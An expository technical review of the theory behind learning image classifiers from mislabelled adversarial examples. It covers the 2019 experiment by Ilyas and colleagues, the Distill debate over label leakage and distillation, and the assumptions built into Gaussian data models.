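# Distributional assumptions in the theory of learning from adversarial examples

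## The experiment to be explained: learning from mislabelled adversarial images (2019)

Perturbation learning trains an image classifier on pictures whose labels look wrong. A researcher changes every picture in an ordinary training set very slightly, so that an existing classifier assigns it to a different class, and then labels the picture with that class. A second classifier, trained from scratch on only these pictures and labels, classifies ordinary pictures correctly far more often than chance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reported this result, and theorists have since tried to derive it mathematically. The name came later, from *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024). Every derivation rests on assumptions, often about the data, and some of those assumptions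 already include much of what the derivation is meant to explain.

### Classifiers and small perturbations

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Here the inputs are images, stored as lists of brightness values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, the dataset used most often in this literature, consists of colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes such as frog, horse and cat. Each photograph is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the training labels. Accuracy on a separate test set shows whether the classifier has learned anything that holds for images outside the training set.

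A classifier with good test accuracy can still misclassify inputs after small, well-chosen changes. Mądry's *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment* shows a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After a pattern scaled to 0.005 of its strength is added, the network labels the photograph "airplane" with 99% confidence, though it looks the same. The added pattern is an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input, computed from a trained classifier, that pushes the classifier's prediction towards a chosen label, called the target label.

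A norm measures the size of a change to an image. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the image's 3,072 numbers. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single number, and the L0 norm is how many numbers change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm. Ilyas and colleagues used the L2 norm with a budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size alters each number by about 0.009, a little over two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

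To find a perturbation within the budget they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout and only the picture changes. At each step the attack computes the loss the classifier would incur if the target label were the right answer, and works out in which direction the pixel values should move to lower that loss fastest. It moves the picture a fixed distance that way. If the total change now exceeds ε, it pulls the picture back to the nearest point within the budget, and then it repeats. Ilyas and colleagues took 100 steps of length 0.1. In symbols, for a picture x, a target label t and a classifier C with loss L, the attack looks for

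x_adv = the x′ that minimises L_C(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε.

### The procedure and its results

The experiment puts this attack to an unusual use.

1. Train a standard classifier on the clean, correctly labelled training set. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network.
2. For each training picture x with true label y, choose a target label t.
3. Run PGD against the standard classifier to push x towards t.
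4. Store the perturbed picture with t as its label, and discard y.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the stored pairs, in the ordinary way, and measure its accuracy on the untouched test set with the true labels.

Step 2 allows two ways to choose the target class. In the random-target set, the target is drawn uniformly from all the classes, including the true one. About one in ten CIFAR-10 pictures therefore keeps its correct label by chance, but what a picture shows doesn't help predict its label. In the shifted-target set, the target is always the class after the true one, with the last class wrapping round to the first, so every CIFAR-10 frog is labelled "horse" and every horse is labelled "ship". What a picture shows therefore predicts its training label perfectly, but the same association gives the wrong label on the test set.

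Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs sorted into nine broad groups of animals. The L2 budget for Restricted ImageNet was 3. Test accuracy on clean pictures was as follows.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
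| Shifted-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of its 203 original ImageNet classes are dog breeds. If the test set has equal numbers of pictures per original class, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, close to 64.4%. It could not have learned that answer from label frequencies, since the shift moves most of the training labels to the class after dog. Still, the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret, and of those, the shifted-target figure of 43.7% is harder to explain away.

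Ilyas and colleagues chose learning rates and similar settings by a search, which might have tuned the results to one test set, so they also tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by other researchers. Classifiers trained on the random-target set scored 55% there, and those trained on the shifted-target set scored 44%. The team also could not pick a favourable moment to stop training, because validation pictures set aside from the perturbed data carry the same strange labels, and accuracy on those pictures does not predict accuracy on clean ones.

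A more telling check replaced the standard classifier in step 1 with a robust one, trained so that perturbations of the same size seldom change its predictions. New classifiers trained on the resulting data scored 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. When Ilyas and colleagues also moved the test labels on by one class, the 5.8% classifier scored 65.5%, so it had learned to predict the shifted labels, such as "horse" for a frog. By contrast, the original shifted-target classifier scored 43.7% on the true test labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. The 25.2% is still well above chance, which suggests that a classifier can learn something from the random-target set even when the attack is weak.

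The result is also easy to reproduce. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each reimplemented the experiment independently. Goh reproduced both sets with L2 attacks. Nakkiran reproduced the shifted-target set with L2 and L∞ attacks and found that the effect persisted across many settings.

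### How wrong labels can teach the right classes

A toy dataset helps explain the result. The one below follows an example in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024). It is based on the assumption that perturbing a picture towards "horse" adds a pattern that real horse photographs also contain but people cannot see.

| Picture | What people see | Invisible pattern | Training label |
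|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a frog | horse | "horse" |
| 2 | a frog | cat | "cat" |
| 3 | a horse | cat | "cat" |
| 4 | a horse | frog | "frog" |
| 5 | a cat | frog | "frog" |
| 6 | a cat | horse | "horse" |

A visible frog is labelled "horse" once and "cat" once, so the visible content does not determine the label. The invisible pattern matches the label every time, and the labels look wrong only to someone who cannot see it. A learner that lowers its training loss will come to rely on this pattern. Clean horse photographs also contain the invisible horse pattern, so the learner will label them correctly.

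Pictures 1, 3 and 5 alone form a small shifted-target set. In this set, however, "visible frog means horse" and "invisible horse means horse" fit the three labels equally well, so the training data give the learner no basis for choosing between them. The two rules' predictions differ only on clean test pictures, where the first rule is always wrong. The 43.7% and 16.2% on CIFAR-10 suggest that the real network learned some of each rule but relied more on the invisible patterns.

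Ilyas and colleagues gave the two columns a formal counterpart. Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. Writing E for the average over the data distribution, they define:

- a **useful** feature, for which E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label;
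- a **robust** feature, which is useful and satisfies E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that it still tends to agree with the label after the worst perturbation δ within the budget;
- a **useful, non-robust** feature, which is useful by a clear margin but fails the robust condition for every γ ≥ 0.

For a linear feature f(x) = w·x + b, the worst perturbation of L2 length ε points along −yw and lowers y·f(x) by exactly ε‖w‖ for every picture. If a feature has an average agreement of 0.4 and a weight vector of length 2, a perturbation budget of 0.5 lowers its agreement to 0.4 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.6, so it helps on clean data but misleads under attack. Because features are scaled to variance one, a pattern that varies only faintly from picture to picture needs large weights, which make it easy to flip.

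In these terms, the random-target set is meant to have non-robust useful features that agree with the new labels, while all other features are uncorrelated with them. In the shifted-target set, the non-robust features should agree with the new labels and the robust ones should disagree with them. Ilyas and colleagues present both as conditions that the attack approximates. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and check each one, so they have to rely on a trained classifier instead.

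The definition is also wider than the idea behind it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed "contaminated" features by adding a useless, fragile signal to a robust, useful one. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, even though only its robust part is predictive. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the point but replied that the shifted-target experiment excludes this case. An attack would flip only the useless part of such a feature, so the robust part would be tied to the wrong label and the new classifier would fail on clean pictures. This is a good argument against contaminated features being the whole explanation of the 43.7%. However, the formal definition still includes features that the experiment excludes, as Ilyas and colleagues say.

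### The feature hypothesis

Most later work sets out to prove the feature hypothesis, which holds that adversarial perturbations look like noise but contain patterns of the target class that help to classify clean data. The rival view at the time was that adversarial examples are accidents of a particular trained model. For example, a classifier might overfit and put a large weight on a coordinate that is uninformative on new pictures. An attacker could then fool it by changing that coordinate. A second classifier trained on the attacked pictures would learn to rely on the same coordinate and do no better than chance on clean ones. Engstrom and colleagues base their case on the contrast with the feature hypothesis, under which the second classifier would do better than chance. The argument is good as long as the perturbations are the only thing the second classifier could have learned from.

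The hypothesis would also explain transfer, the long-known fact that perturbations computed for one network often fool another. If both networks rely on the same patterns in the data, a change to those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on a shifted-target set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Success across architectures also makes it unlikely that the perturbations merely copy the first network's weights into the second.

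Proponents of the feature hypothesis say that useful patterns account for some adversarial examples, and they accept that others may be plain errors. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that are errors in this sense. They fool the classifier they were made for, but a new classifier trained on the perturbed images learns nothing about real data. A proof of the hypothesis therefore has to be about particular attacks, and it has to assume more than that a perturbation changes a prediction.

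### Two procedures that look similar

Adversarial training also uses adversarial examples, but it aims to produce a classifier that stays accurate under attack. It keeps the true label on each perturbed picture, so a frog perturbed towards "horse" is still labelled "frog", and it recomputes the perturbations against the current network during training. Perturbation learning computes the perturbations once, using an already trained classifier, and trains on the wrong labels. The test pictures are clean, and robustness is not a goal.

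Research on noisy labels deals with training sets in which some labels are wrong, say 20%, so a model can still learn from the correct majority. The shifted-target and random-target sets have no such majority, because every label in the first is wrong and the labels in the second are independent of what the pictures show.

It also matters that the second classifier starts from scratch, because it can learn the classes only from the perturbed data. In a related experiment in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a trained ResNet-18 kept its test accuracy after 20 further epochs on adversarial examples with their wrong labels, but it only had to retain what it had already learned.

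### Distributional assumptions and leakage

To prove that such a network will do well on clean pictures, a theorist has to connect its training data with data it has not seen. Without some connection the claim is false, because the test labels could be unrelated to anything in the training set. Nobody has a formula for this connection in photographs, so proofs usually assume something about how the data are distributed or arranged, which is called a distributional assumption. One common assumption is that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, a bell-shaped scatter of points around a centre. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model with two such clouds in the same paper. Another common assumption is that the training samples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two different samples is tiny compared with their squared lengths.

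These conditions make the mathematics tractable, but they can also settle the question in advance. Suppose a theorist assumes that every picture consists of visible content plus a faint code for its label. The attack overwrites the code, the new classifier learns to read the code, and a short proof shows that it succeeds on clean pictures. The proof would be valid, but it would assume that the code exists, which is the point in dispute. Ilyas and colleagues point out that two earlier theoretical models of adversarial examples, built for other purposes, make a similar assumption, adding to each input a weak signal that encodes the true label.

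Experiments have a matching weakness called leakage, in which label information reaches the learner by a route other than the one under study. Suppose a host wants to test whether guests can recognise an expensive wine by taste, but unthinkingly pours it into the better glasses. Even if the guests identify it every time, the host can't tell whether they recognised the taste or the glass.

Perturbation learning experiments test whether a classifier can learn from the invisible pattern, so any visible feature that happens to go with the new label is a confounder. For example, Kumano and colleagues remark that a frog photograph labelled "horse" might have horses in the background. Random targets should average out such accidents, because horses are then no more common behind frogs labelled "horse" than behind frogs labelled "cat". The attack itself can introduce a more serious confounder. Goh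 (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised the possibility that it slightly strengthens robust features in the direction of the target label. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single visible feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack budget that can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is uncorrelated with the label before the attack and has a correlation of +0.1 afterwards. A learner that finds this weak correlation can tell every clean cat from every clean dog without using any invisible pattern. With shifted labels, the attack only moves the correlation from −1 to −0.9, so a learner that relied on the feature would get every clean picture wrong.

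## How label information can leak into the experiment (2019)

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the experiment, with replies from Ilyas and colleagues. Three of the comments, which Engstrom and colleagues group together, concern what the second classifier had learned from, and the case for the feature hypothesis depends on the answer.

### Visible features that the attack strengthens

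The table below lists the cases in Engstrom and colleagues' cat-and-dog example. The visible feature is f, and the target label t is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". When targets are random, four cases are equally common.

| Picture | Target label | f before the attack | f after the attack | t × f after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | "cat" | +1 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| cat | "dog" | +1 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
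| dog | "cat" | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| dog | "dog" | −1 | −1.1 | +1.1 |

The last column averages +0.1, which is the correlation with the random targets. The shifted-target set contains only the two middle rows, so its correlation is −0.9.

A linear learner trained on all four rows gives f a positive weight, although the sign of f matches only half of the training labels. But a correlation of +0.1 doesn't guarantee that a learner will classify clean pictures correctly. A more flexible learner could fit all four rows by predicting "cat" when f is above +1 or between −1 and 0, and "dog" otherwise. This rule would be no use for clean pictures, because their values are exactly +1 or −1, the edges of those ranges.

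The same calculation works for any linear feature f(x) = w·x + b when there are two classes. Let ρ be the feature's average agreement with the true label. An attack with L2 budget ε can raise t × f by at most ε‖w‖. If it spends the whole budget on this feature, the correlation with the target label becomes

- **random targets:** 0 + ε‖w‖
- **shifted targets:** −ρ + ε‖w‖

Goh measures a linear feature's robustness with the same two terms, as ρ − ε‖w‖, which is positive for a robust feature. The feature's correlation with the labels in the shifted-target set is this number with its sign reversed. With two classes, a linear feature that is robust at the attack's budget is therefore always negatively correlated with the labels in that set, however the attack uses its budget. In the random-target set, any linear feature can gain a positive correlation, whether or not it is robust.

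This makes the shifted-target set the stronger control, and Engstrom and colleagues say the risk of leakage was one of the main reasons they built it. The shifted targets also make the learner's task harder, because the visible content of each picture now favours a wrong answer. The 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 may therefore understate how much a model can learn from the perturbations alone.

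### Goh's measurement

Goh wanted to measure how much visible information the attack had put into the CIFAR-10 sets, which required features that were certain to be robust. Goh trained a robust linear classifier and used its ten weight vectors, one per class, as features of the form w·x. A short calculation gives the exact effect of the worst perturbation on a linear feature, so Goh did not have to rely on an attack that might have been too weak.

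The original paper defines robustness only for two classes. Goh proposed two versions for ten classes, and the features satisfy both. The first requires that a feature's average agreement with at least one class not become negative under any L2 perturbation of length up to 0.25. The second requires that the classifier that supplies the features keep its prediction for at least 80% of test images under any such perturbation.

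Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the perturbed pictures, using only these ten numbers per picture. On clean test pictures, it scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the shifted-target set, where guessing would score 10%. So the attack had made the visible features informative enough about the random targets for a very simple learner to exploit. Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might carry more information. With shifted targets, the visible features hurt accuracy, as the two-class calculation predicts.

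The certified radius of 0.25 is half the attack budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used, so a feature that is robust at 0.25 might still flip at 0.5. The 6.81% result suggests this mostly didn't happen, because features that had flipped towards the target class would have helped on clean pictures.

Goh describes the two results as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%". The 44% matches the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. The 88% should almost certainly be 63.3%, their figure for the random-target set on CIFAR-10, because Goh's features and test pictures come from CIFAR-10. Two of their other figures are close to 88%. One is 87.9%, which is in the next column of the same table but is for Restricted ImageNet. The other is 87.68%, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on a different set, which they made by imitating a standard classifier's internal responses.

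The correction makes the leakage look more important. Measured against the corrected 63.3% rather than 88%, the linear classifier's accuracy rises from a 27% share to 37%. Counting only accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing, the share rises from 17% to 25%. But these shares don't show how much of the ResNet-50's accuracy comes from visible cues, because a ResNet-50 trained on whole pictures might not use the cues that the linear classifier used, or might use visible cues that the linear classifier didn't.

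Goh's two figures are close to the 25.2% and 5.8% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained when they computed the perturbations from a robust classifier. Those perturbations should alter mainly robust features, so both experiments isolate visible information, though in different ways. The 25.2% is below the peak accuracy, because accuracy fell during training and Ilyas and colleagues report the final value. Still, both results are far below 63.3%, so visible leakage is unlikely to account for most of the random-target result.

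### Labels that carry a trained model's knowledge

Another suspicion concerns the labels. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) left the pictures unchanged and took the wrong labels from a trained network. Wallace trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, or passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. The network then labelled all 50,000 training pictures, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 that it had labelled wrongly, along with those wrong labels. A second ResNet-18, trained from scratch on this set alone, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

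A new network can learn from the wrong labels because the first network's mistakes aren't random. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a moderately accurate network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It labels a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which often holds in clean pictures.

Wallace went further with MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes). A network with 99.1% accuracy on the digits was used to label the clothes as if they were digits, so that a dress might become an "8". A second network, trained only on clothes with these labels, scored 91.04% on real digits. After Wallace rescaled the clothes pictures to have the same mean and variance as the digits, the score rose to 94.5%.

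Wallace regards perturbation learning as a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. When the attack succeeds, the standard classifier assigns the target label to the perturbed picture. The new classifier therefore trains on tens of thousands of pictures labeled as the standard classifier would label them. Wallace argues that the perturbations aren't needed for learning.

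That conclusion is right about mislabelled data in general, but it doesn't show that the perturbations had no effect in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. In Wallace's experiments, the teacher labels fixed pictures, so its labels carry information about the features it detects in them. In the random-target set, the labels are random and the standard classifier influences only the pixels. Any information from that classifier must therefore enter through the perturbation, though the perturbation could still consist of strengthened visible features.

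Engstrom and colleagues accept the term "distillation" but say it describes their own hypothesis. They argue that since the second classifier succeeds even when its architecture differs from the first one's, it can't be copying the weights and must be acquiring the first one's features. They also deny that a model can always be recovered from enough of its predictions. They say that d + 1 labelled random points are enough to recover a linear classifier in d dimensions, but that a deep network can fit so many different labellings that its predictions on a training set don't determine it. As evidence, they cite earlier work by Milli and colleagues, who couldn't reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random Gaussian inputs.

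The argument about the number of points is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only what the answers logically determine. A student trained by gradient descent may come close to its teacher even if the answers don't fully determine the teacher. Wallace's student reached 91.04% on MNIST digits after training only on images of clothes. But MNIST is a much easier task than CIFAR-10, so this doesn't show that a ResNet-50 would be as easy to imitate.

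Another of Wallace's experiments bears on whether a student network can learn something from its teacher that was never a real pattern in the data. Wallace scattered 32 points at random over a square and gave each a random label from two classes, so that no pattern could predict the label of a new point. A small network memorised all 32. Wallace then moved the points by up to 0.12 in the L∞ norm until the network misclassified them, and trained a new network on the moved points with those wrong labels. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Random guessing would get 23 or more right about 1% of the time.

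This is one small example, and its test points are the ones the teacher had memorised, but it suggests that perturbation learning can transmit a teacher's answers even when there are no useful features to transmit. A mathematical result might likewise establish only prediction agreement, meaning that the classifier trained on perturbations gives an input the same label as the standard classifier, whether or not that label is correct. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier is tested against the true labels of pictures that neither network has trained on, so agreement with the teacher helps only because the teacher classifies new pictures well.

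In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) systematically studied how student models inherit memorised answers from their teachers. The teachers gave soft labels, which list a probability for every class instead of naming only the most likely one. In one example, a teacher memorised random labels from three classes for points in a plane. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points classified about 50% of the remaining points correctly. A student that received only the class names scored about 30%, no better than guessing.

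In their experiments on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), the student's performance stopped depending on the teacher once the soft labels were close to plain class names. Perturbation learning uses plain class names, so little information probably leaks this way. Some may still leak, because the attack has moved each picture across the standard classifier's boundary, and the picture's new position contains information about where that boundary lies. This could explain how Wallace's new network recovered so many of the random labels.

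### Perturbations that fool one network and teach nothing

A new classifier can learn from pictures labelled in agreement with the standard one for some kinds of perturbation but not others. Nakkiran showed this by building perturbations that fool one particular network and as few others as possible. The worry was that ordinary PGD mixes real features into its perturbations. For example, aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "airplane" may make it bluer.

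Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, f, as the network to attack, and ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. For a picture with true label y and target label t, the attack looks for a nearby picture x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y).

The first term pushes f towards the target class. The second keeps the other ten networks on the true class, which discourages changes that would also push them towards the target. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with this attack and with ordinary PGD, using an L2 budget of 2.5 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the table, "fools a new network" means that a newly trained ResNet-18 assigns the target label to the perturbed picture. The last two columns give the accuracy of a classifier trained on the perturbed pictures, first on the true test labels and then on test labels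 shifted to the next class.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| L∞, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new perturbations fool f almost as reliably as PGD does, but they hardly ever fool another network. A classifier trained on them learns the shifted labels and does worse than chance on the true ones. In both kinds of set, the labels almost always match f's predictions. Engstrom and colleagues use this result against Wallace, since distillation as Wallace describes it can't explain why a classifier learns the true classes from one set but not the other.

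The second term of the loss complicates the interpretation of the result. It keeps target features out, but it also rewards x′ for looking more like its true class to the other networks. A perturbed frog may therefore have stronger frog patterns than before but carry the label "horse". Training on such pictures would teach a network to answer "horse" for frogs, which could help lower the accuracy to 2.8%. Nakkiran mentions a variant that only subtracts the other networks' push towards the target class. It works well for small budgets, but the chosen loss is easier to minimise at larger ones.

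Random targets remove most of this difficulty because strengthened frog patterns then appear equally often with every label. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested both random and shifted targets. With ordinary PGD, classifiers trained on random targets scored 62.0%, and those trained on shifted targets scored 33.4%. With Nakkiran's kind of perturbation, the scores were 11.3% and 7.8%. The 11.3% is close to guessing, so these perturbations seem to contain almost nothing that a new network can use. Crawford and colleagues add that some leakage of non-robust features may remain and could be hard to remove completely.

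Engstrom and colleagues welcomed Nakkiran's result. They replied that removing the flaws of individual models won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as some of them come from useful features. Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer between networks, and networks don't learn anything useful from them, which Engstrom and colleagues saw as further evidence that transfer and learning are linked. When they added Nakkiran's set to their earlier comparison of the two across architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

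They responded less convincingly to the suggestion that ordinary PGD might only leak a few features of the target class. They argued that if the leak were small, a network trained on shifted targets would rely mostly on the visible content, whereas their own network did better on true labels than on shifted ones. But Nakkiran's figures for PGD under the L∞ norm show the opposite, with 23.7% accuracy on true labels and 40.4% on shifted ones. Under the L2 norm, accuracy is only slightly higher on the true labels. The two groups used different networks, budgets and numbers of attack steps, so the cause of the difference isn't clear. Both found accuracy well above 10% on the true labels, but whether a network relies more on invisible patterns than visible ones depends on the set-up.

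Nakkiran also described a dataset in which, by design, no fragile pattern predicts the class. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1. Of the labels, 10% are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two colours perfectly and withstand any L∞ perturbation up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction for almost every test image. The network was still robust after one epoch, and Nakkiran attributes the later weakness to fitting the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues agree that label noise and overfitting are essential to the effect.

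It follows that small perturbations can fool a network trained on data without useful non-robust features, but only under a common-sense notion of a feature. Nakkiran considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition vacuous because under it every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the data and differs only elsewhere. A theorem that uses the definition has to restrict which functions count as features, or its conclusion may be true of every dataset.

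### What the controls rule out and what they leave possible

Nakkiran's perturbations show that agreement with the standard classifier is not enough to teach a new one. They do not explain why ordinary PGD finds patterns that other networks share. The data might contain those patterns, as the feature hypothesis holds, or similar networks trained in similar ways might develop the same quirks. Classifiers trained on PGD examples are accurate on clean pictures, which is evidence that shared quirks are not the whole explanation.

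Training the second classifier from fresh random weights prevents another kind of leak, which researchers later discovered and called subliminal learning. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses an experiment, introduced by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which a teacher network has extra outputs that play no part in its training on MNIST digits. A student learns to reproduce only these extra outputs, on unrelated inputs such as random noise. It then recognises digits much better than chance, without having seen a digit or a digit label. The theoretical account of Cloud and colleagues relies on the teacher and student starting from the same initial weights, which the two classifiers of Ilyas and colleagues did not.

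However, a network with fresh weights and a different architecture can still pick up some traits from its teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a preference can pass between language models that share neither initial weights nor architecture. For image classifiers, performance on the clean test set is therefore better evidence that what passed between the networks was useful than success across architectures is.

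When the targets are shifted, a visible feature that identifies a single class can't explain the correct answers. With ten classes, however, not all visible information becomes misleading. CIFAR-10 orders its classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck. When every label shifts to the next class, eight of the ten classes still get a label of the same broad kind, animal or vehicle. Only automobiles, which become "bird", and horses, which become "ship", switch between the two kinds.

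A learner that could see only whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle, and guessed at random among the labels it had seen with that kind, would score about 16% on clean pictures, compared with 10% for blind guessing. This is far below 43.7%, and Goh's 6.81% suggests that finer visible features outweigh the broad one when a learner has nothing else to use. But a network could use visible features to tell animals from vehicles and invisible ones to choose the class within each kind, so some of the 43.7% might depend on visible content.

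The control also does not show how the invisible patterns relate to the visible ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features are small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than separate statistical accidents of the dataset. To check this, they built test pictures in which only robust features should be informative. They altered a randomly chosen picture until a robust classifier's last internal layer responded to it as it did to another picture, and gave it the other picture's label. A classifier that relied on non-robust features unrelated to the visible patterns should fail on these pictures.

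Springer and colleagues trained one classifier on random targets and another on permuted targets, to control for the leakage that Goh had found. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on permuted targets scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on the altered pictures, depending on the robustness of the classifier used to make them. These scores are so close to chance (10%) that broad visible features could explain the difference if the permutation was the same shift by one class. On a version of Restricted ImageNet with smaller pictures, the scores were between 21.8% and 24.4%. Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1% for this dataset, which is correct only if the nine classes are equally common in the test set.

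The evidence that robust and non-robust features overlap is therefore suggestive but not firm. If they do overlap, a data model that puts them in separate coordinates separates them more cleanly than they are separated in photographs.

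## What simple data models build in: Gaussians, sparse codes, clusters and subspaces (2019–2023)

Perturbation learning can work on a dataset with only two numbers per picture, one for the visible content and one for a faint pattern. Between 2019 and 2023, theorists proved results about adversarial perturbations for larger datasets of this kind, made of Gaussian classes, sparse codes, clusters or low-dimensional subspaces. None of the five proofs below involves a second classifier trained on target labels, but each data model largely determines the direction of the perturbations, and therefore whether a second classifier could learn anything from them.

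### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs of the positive class follow a Gaussian distribution with centre μ, and those of the negative class follow the same distribution around −μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the inputs scatter around their centre in each direction. Maximum likelihood training estimates μ and Σ from the data and assigns each new input to the class under which it is more probable. With unlimited data, this gives a linear rule:

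predict the sign of w·x, where w = Σ⁻¹μ.

If the coordinates vary independently, each weight is the centre's value in that coordinate divided by the coordinate's variance. A coordinate with very low variance therefore gets a large weight, even if the two centres are close together in it.

| | Visible coordinate | Faint coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Class centres | ±1 | ±0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.05 |
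| Weight | 1 | 0.1 / 0.05² = 40 |

A classifier would label 84% of inputs correctly using only the visible coordinate, 98% using only the faint one, and 98.7% using both. At the centre of the positive class, w·x is 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. A step of length s against w lowers this by about 40s, so a step of 0.125 reaches the boundary. If the classifier used only the visible coordinate, it would take a step of 1 to reach the boundary.

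The attack measures this step by its ordinary length, 0.125. The classifier in effect measures it in standard deviations of the data, and 0.125 is 2.5 standard deviations in the faint coordinate. Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to this mismatch between the two measures. In their theorem, the attack makes an input as improbable as possible under its own class and pays a penalty for the size of the change. The theorem states the penalty as C times the length, but the formula follows from a penalty on the squared length. In a coordinate with variance σ², an input that deviates from its centre by v moves a further v/(Cσ² − 1). Its average squared deviation, in units of the variance, rises from 1 to

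(Cσ² / (Cσ² − 1))².

Adding this up over all d coordinates and subtracting d gives the extra loss. With C = 4 and two coordinates of variance 1, the extra loss is 1.56. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5, which have the same total, it is 3.44. Ilyas and colleagues prove that for a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when all the variances are equal, and that the two measures then differ only by a constant factor.

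The centre μ does not appear in this formula. The perturbation pushes an input further out on the side of its class's centre where it already lies, so on average it doesn't point towards the other class. The theorem therefore explains vulnerability without showing that perturbations contain patterns of the target class.

An attack on the classifier's decision does point towards the other class, because it moves every input by ε along w or against it. Ilyas and colleagues did not work out perturbation learning for this model, but the calculation is short. Suppose the second classifier also uses maximum likelihood and has unlimited data. Its average agreement with the true labels of clean inputs is then

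- **random targets:** ε‖w‖ / (1 + w·μ)
- **shifted targets:** ε‖w‖ − w·μ

The first expression is always positive. The second is positive when ε is larger than w·μ/‖w‖, the distance from a class centre to the boundary. In the example, with a budget of 0.25, accuracy on clean inputs is 76% for random targets and 94% for shifted ones. On CIFAR-10 the random targets gave the better result, so the model reproduces the experiment's success but reverses the order of the two kinds of target.

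So in this model, an attack strong enough to move the average input across the boundary always produces data from which the second classifier learns something. The argument assumes only that the classes have different averages and the same scatter, and it doesn't depend on any property of photographs.

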